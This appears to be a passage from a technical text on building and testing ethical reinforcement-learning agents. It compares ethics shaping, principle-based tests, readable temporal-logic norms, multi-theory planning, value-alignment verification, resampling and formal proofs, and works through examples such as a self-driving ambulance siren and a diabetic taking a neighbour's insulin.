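Wu and Lin ran three simulations. In the first, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, past 16 babies, five of whom were crying. Its task reward was 20 for the milk minus 1 per step, regardless of what happened to the babies. With shaping, the robot ran over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the task about as quickly as without shaping. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it planned its whole route while they reacted only to babies next to them. In the second, a car lost 20 for a collision and gained 0.5 for driving straight. With shaping, it hit far fewer wounded cats, with no significant change in collisions. In the third, a car with shaping picked up more of the confused elderly people on the road but earned slightly less task reward.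 Wu and Lin report the results for the best-performing weights, so a designer who had to guess the weights might do worse.

The method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time. The simulations couldn't test this assumption, because Wu and Lin generated the "human" data themselves. In the first simulation, they used random walks that obeyed the rules about babies with probability 0.95. In the second, their simulated drivers put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions with other cars, an order that many designers would reverse.

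If most people break a norm, ethics shaping can penalise an agent for keeping it. Suppose 97% of nurses skip a hygiene check on busy shifts. Only 3% do the check, so with $\tau_n$ at 5% the method penalises a robot that does it. It can also penalise harmless actions because they are unusual. The method treats what is common as right, an inference that the is-ought argument rejects.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) also keeps the task separate from the ethics, but it uses classifiers trained to recognise unethical acts such as stealing and physical harm. The classifiers adjust the choices of an agent that has already learned to score well in games. Violations fell as the classifiers' weight rose and were lowest at 0.8. This method avoids the assumption about most people, and a designer can change the weight without retraining the agent, but somebody still has to decide which acts count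 as unethical.

### Principles from reasoning, facts from data

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim and colleagues take three principles from ethical theory (generalisation, maximising utility and respect for autonomy) instead of learning norms, and use data only to check facts. Each principle, applied to an action plan (an action and the reasons for it), yields a "test proposition" that must be true if the plan is ethical.

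Under the generalisation principle, an agent must be able to believe that its reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way. In logical notation, the test proposition is

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

Here $C(a)$ means that the reasons apply to agent $a$, and $A(a)$ means that $a$ takes the action. The arrow $\Rightarrow_x$ means that $x$ regards the reasons as justifying the action, $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that".

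Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. The test goes as follows:

1. The reason is that the siren gets the ambulance to its destination sooner.
2. Imagine that every ambulance uses its siren for this reason on every trip, including trips that aren't emergencies.
3. The test proposition is that the siren could still get this ambulance there sooner.
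4. Collect evidence on what drivers would do. If most of them would start ignoring sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

Only step 4 uses data. A survey in which most people approved of using sirens on every trip wouldn't make the plan acceptable, although it would change the behaviour of a program trained on people's approval. Popular opinion can still matter as a fact that affects an action's consequences. In some places drivers expect others to join a main road without waiting for a gap, and they adjust their driving to allow for it. Elsewhere the same move causes accidents, so the utility principle rules it out there.

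With this method, as with the archive's privacy rule, a factual mistake can make a sound principle give the wrong answer. Nobody has seen a city where every ambulance always uses its siren, so the evidence would have to come from drivers' guesses about their own reactions. The answer also depends on how the designer describes the reasons for an action. For example, a plan to use the siren only in emergencies would pass. Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action, but the designer has to state them honestly.

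Their autonomy principle can also ignore how likely a harm is. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely. Braking could cause a crash, but the driver can rationally believe the crash might be avoided, even if that is improbable, so braking doesn't violate the other driver's autonomy. Not braking is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, so the driver must brake. An expected-utility program would compare the two risks before choosing, which seems better if the crash is nearly certain and would kill several people.

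*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) uses a similar division. Its logic tests an action and its purpose against Kant's principle of universal law. The logic handled three cases from Kantian ethics without built-in moral intuitions, but it too needs enough factual background knowledge.

### Norms that people can read

Some designers will still want to learn norms from behaviour. They can learn them in a form that people can inspect. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, infer formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events. In this language, G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". From nurses who skip checks, such an algorithm might learn

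$$G(\text{busy} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{check})$$

which means that nurses never do the check when they are busy. A hospital manager can read this line and delete it, but would struggle to find the same habit in a table of thousands of learned rewards.

The algorithm searches for short formulas that explain the behaviour well. It measures the fit by "violation cost", the smallest discounted number of steps that would have to be skipped for the formula to hold. If the formula is "the room is always clean" and the room is dirty only at the first three steps, the violation cost with a discount of 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A good formula has a much lower violation cost for the person's behaviour than for random behaviour.

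Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this in two small simulations. In the first, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, with a 1% chance of success each time. When the algorithm used only what happened, it usually returned a formula that can never be true, because the good state almost never occurred. When it used what the agent was trying to do, it returned the correct formula, "always good", in all 20 runs. In the second, a robot had to keep vacuuming until a room was clean. The algorithm never found that formula, but it found shorter ones, such as "the room is always clean", that lead to the same behaviour in that simulation. With the agent's actions included, a run took about nine hours, even though the simulation had only 77 states.

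So readable norms have the same identifiability problem as rewards. In another house, a robot whose norm is to keep the room always clean might lock the children out, while one that only has to vacuum until the room is clean would not. The advantage of readable norms is that a person can see how the two formulas differ and choose one. Kasenberg (2018) explains in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* that the search returns a set of candidates so that a person can make this choice. When norms conflict, the agent minimises a weighted sum of their violation costs, and another algorithm learns the weights from behaviour. Nobody can tell whether a weight is too low by reading it, so the weights need testing.

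### Several moral theories at once

Most models so far reduce every consideration to one total. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps several moral theories separate and lets the people affected rank them, with ties allowed. For each possible outcome of a plan, the method checks whether someone looking back could object under one of the theories. An objection counts if another plan could have turned out better by that theory and was the better prospect beforehand. A higher-ranked theory that favours the plan blocks objections from lower-ranked ones. A plan's "non-acceptability" is the probability of ending in an outcome open to objection, added up over the theories, and the method selects the plan with the lowest figure.

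The case study is about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In a simple version, Hal survives with probability 0.16 if he waits. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With a utility of −10 for each death, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has −5, so a utilitarian would steal. An absolute ban on theft requires Hal to wait.

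If the two theories rank equally, stealing has a non-acceptability of 1 because it breaks the ban in every outcome. Waiting is open to objection only if Hal dies, so its non-acceptability is 0.84. Under this method, Hal should therefore wait.

The full experiment runs in ten-minute steps, with a delivery after 200 minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin and a 20% chance of being caught on the way. Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step without hers.

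| Theories and their ranking | Selected plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's and a ban on theft, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on theft without compensation, then Carla's | Steal and leave money | 0.147 |

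Adding the ban raises the figure by only 0.128. This matches the chance that Hal survives two steps and isn't caught, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, so the ban seems to count only when Hal lives long enough to take the insulin. Someone who believes in an absolute ban would object to the plan however likely it was to fail. A designer could make the ban absolute by ranking it above the other theories, without inventing a penalty for theft.

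The table isn't evidence that compensation helps. Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability partly recovers when Hal can compensate Carla, but the last row also ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's, and that change alone lowers the figure by 0.109 when there is no ban.

The method doesn't require an exchange rate between theories, though its answers still depend on the probabilities. It solved each version in under a tenth of a second, but there were only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

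### How close each number is to reversing a decision

All these designs leave some numbers or facts to be learned, and a designer can test them in several ways. The simplest is to calculate each learned number's break-even value, such as the 3.33 for a pedestrian's death in the car program, and check whether it falls within the range consistent with the data.

In the archive with the privacy rule, where opening a file has a value of 5 and harm has a value of -1,000, the break-even risk is 0.5%. If the archive has opened 400 files and one of them harmed someone, the estimated risk is half that. But the 95% upper limit is about 1.2%, so the records aren't enough to determine whether the archive should open more files.

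This test detects decisions that rest on too little data. It misses numbers that are precise but wrong, like those of the American health program that used spending as a substitute for medical need. Testing one number at a time also misses errors that combine. In the archive example, either the risk or the severity of the harm would have to double to reverse the decision. But if both are 50% higher than estimated, the expected harm is 0.375% × 1,500 = 5.6, which is more than the benefit.

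Designers can also start from the norm and work out which numbers it permits. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use this idea to build a short "driver's test" for a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For every state, they take an action $a$ that is best under the human's reward and an action $b$ that isn't. The robot's weights $w'$ pass if

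$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0$$

in every case, where $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ lists the expected feature totals after taking $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Many of these conditions follow from others, so the test can leave them out.

For example, suppose an archive's staff judge that exposing a private record is worse than refusing three requests, but not as bad as refusing ten. The weight on privacy must then be between 3 and 10 times the weight on access. Learned weights with a privacy-to-access ratio of 5 pass, and those with a ratio of 12 fail. A question about refusing two requests would be redundant, because its answer follows from the answer about three.

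Brown and colleagues prove that such a test can verify a robot exactly if the tester can inspect its weights or ask which of two courses of action it prefers. Watching the robot's actions isn't enough, because it might act differently the next time it is in the same state. In a driving simulation with a computer in place of the human, the best tests classified every set of weights correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%. The method requires the human and the robot to use the same features, so it can't detect a consideration that the designer left out.

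### Test cases labelled by the norm

A program that copies its raters perfectly will pass any test they labelled, even if they all ignore the norm, so the labels have to come from the norm. In the driving study by Mbrice and colleagues, the 42.5% result exposed a divergence because the codebook determined the right answers, not the raters. The researchers had first asked a separate group of graders to apply the codebook to each scenario, and they rewrote rules when the graders disagreed. This is good practice because an ambiguous rule can otherwise look like a fault in the program, but the researchers didn't record how often the graders agreed.

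*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a version that uses an expert instead of a codebook. A machine passes the "ethical Turing test" if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. The test can show that a program disagrees with the ethicist, but not that the ethicist is wrong.

Test cases detect divergences only in situations like the ones they contain. To measure how much this matters, recent work on language models has compared reward models' accuracy on test cases with the results of using them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy strongly predicted the results when the reward model only had to pick the best of several answers. When researchers trained a language model on the reward, the result also depended on whether that model and the reward model came from the same family.

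*R-Align* (2026) found that the reward models' accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the trained models, partly because the accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from. A score that also checked whether the reward model's reasoning was good correlated at 0.95. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used several measures of agreement between rankings. Spearman's rank correlation was at best 0.37 for training and 0.26 for picking answers, while the weighted version of Kendall's tau reached 0.48 and 0.34. The Spearman figures are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the researchers ranked only six models. With so few models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

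Test cases therefore seem most trustworthy for programs that choose among a few options, and less so for policies heavily optimised for a learned reward. This fits Gao and colleagues' findings on over-optimisation. The result on reasons is encouraging for ethical programs because designers can inspect their reasons. They can check, for example, whether a program withheld a file because it was private or merely because it was old. However, none of this evidence comes from ethical programs, and Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that systematic evaluation of ethical reinforcement learning agents is still an open problem.

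### Retraining on resampled records

Another test is to draw records at random from the training data, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then retrain the model on it and see whether its decisions change. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much the decisions depend on which cases happened to be recorded.

In van Otterlo's eleven archive records, Ann's failure is the only one by someone with a high h-index. A resample omits it with probability $(10/11)^{11}$, or 35%, and the estimated chance of authority for such people is then 1 instead of about 8/9. A single record therefore determines whether they are estimated to have authority always or only usually.

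The result for Carol is misleading, however. She and Bob are the only researchers with a low h-index, and both failed. A resample leaves both of them out 11% of the time and then has no data on such researchers. In the other 89%, the estimate for a low h-index is zero. The conclusion that Carol should never get a valuable document therefore looks solid, although it rests on two failures with the same document. Resampling can't show whether she would have succeeded with a document she was never given. It also can't detect a bias that all the raters share, because every resample contains it.

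Designers should also vary the starting values. A number that the records give no information about, such as the archive program's probability of help from a colleague, keeps its starting value, so it changes from run to run while the others settle. Retraining might also have revealed the mistaken value of 0.99999999 for a low h-index.

### Proving that a program keeps a rule

Van Otterlo suggests proving properties of ethical programs, such as that a car program always reaches a value of at least 10. A proof covers every case the model can represent, including rare ones that tests on examples can miss. But this guarantee would be of little use, because the program measures value with its own utilities. Multiplying them all by ten could make a failing program pass without changing any of its decisions.

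Proving something about what the car does would be more useful. Suppose designers want it never to kill more than three pedestrians to save its one passenger. If hitting the wall has a penalty of 30 and each pedestrian's death has a penalty of $x$, driving into four pedestrians has a penalty of $4x$, so the car hits the wall if $x$ is above 7.5. With more than four pedestrians, the penalty for driving into them is even larger. The property therefore holds for every $x$ above 7.5, and it still holds after retraining if the new estimate is also above 7.5. If the algorithm learns an $x$ of 7, the proof fails, and the designers know before the car is on the road.

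Researchers have verified ethical programs in this way. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that simulates the results of its options and uses an explicit logic to pick the most ethical one. A model checker, a program that searches through all possible states, can verify the system. *Formal Raising* (2026) explains that such verification can establish that an agent selects the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy. More recent work has extended formal verification to obligations that unfold over time and to a drone whose possible actions researchers classify as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

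A proof will reveal any conflict between the program and the stated property, however rare the situation. It can't show that the property captures the intended norm, or that the model matches the world. The proof about the car relies on the program's own count of pedestrians. If the program classifies a pedestrian as a trash can, the car can drive into four people and the proof will still be valid.
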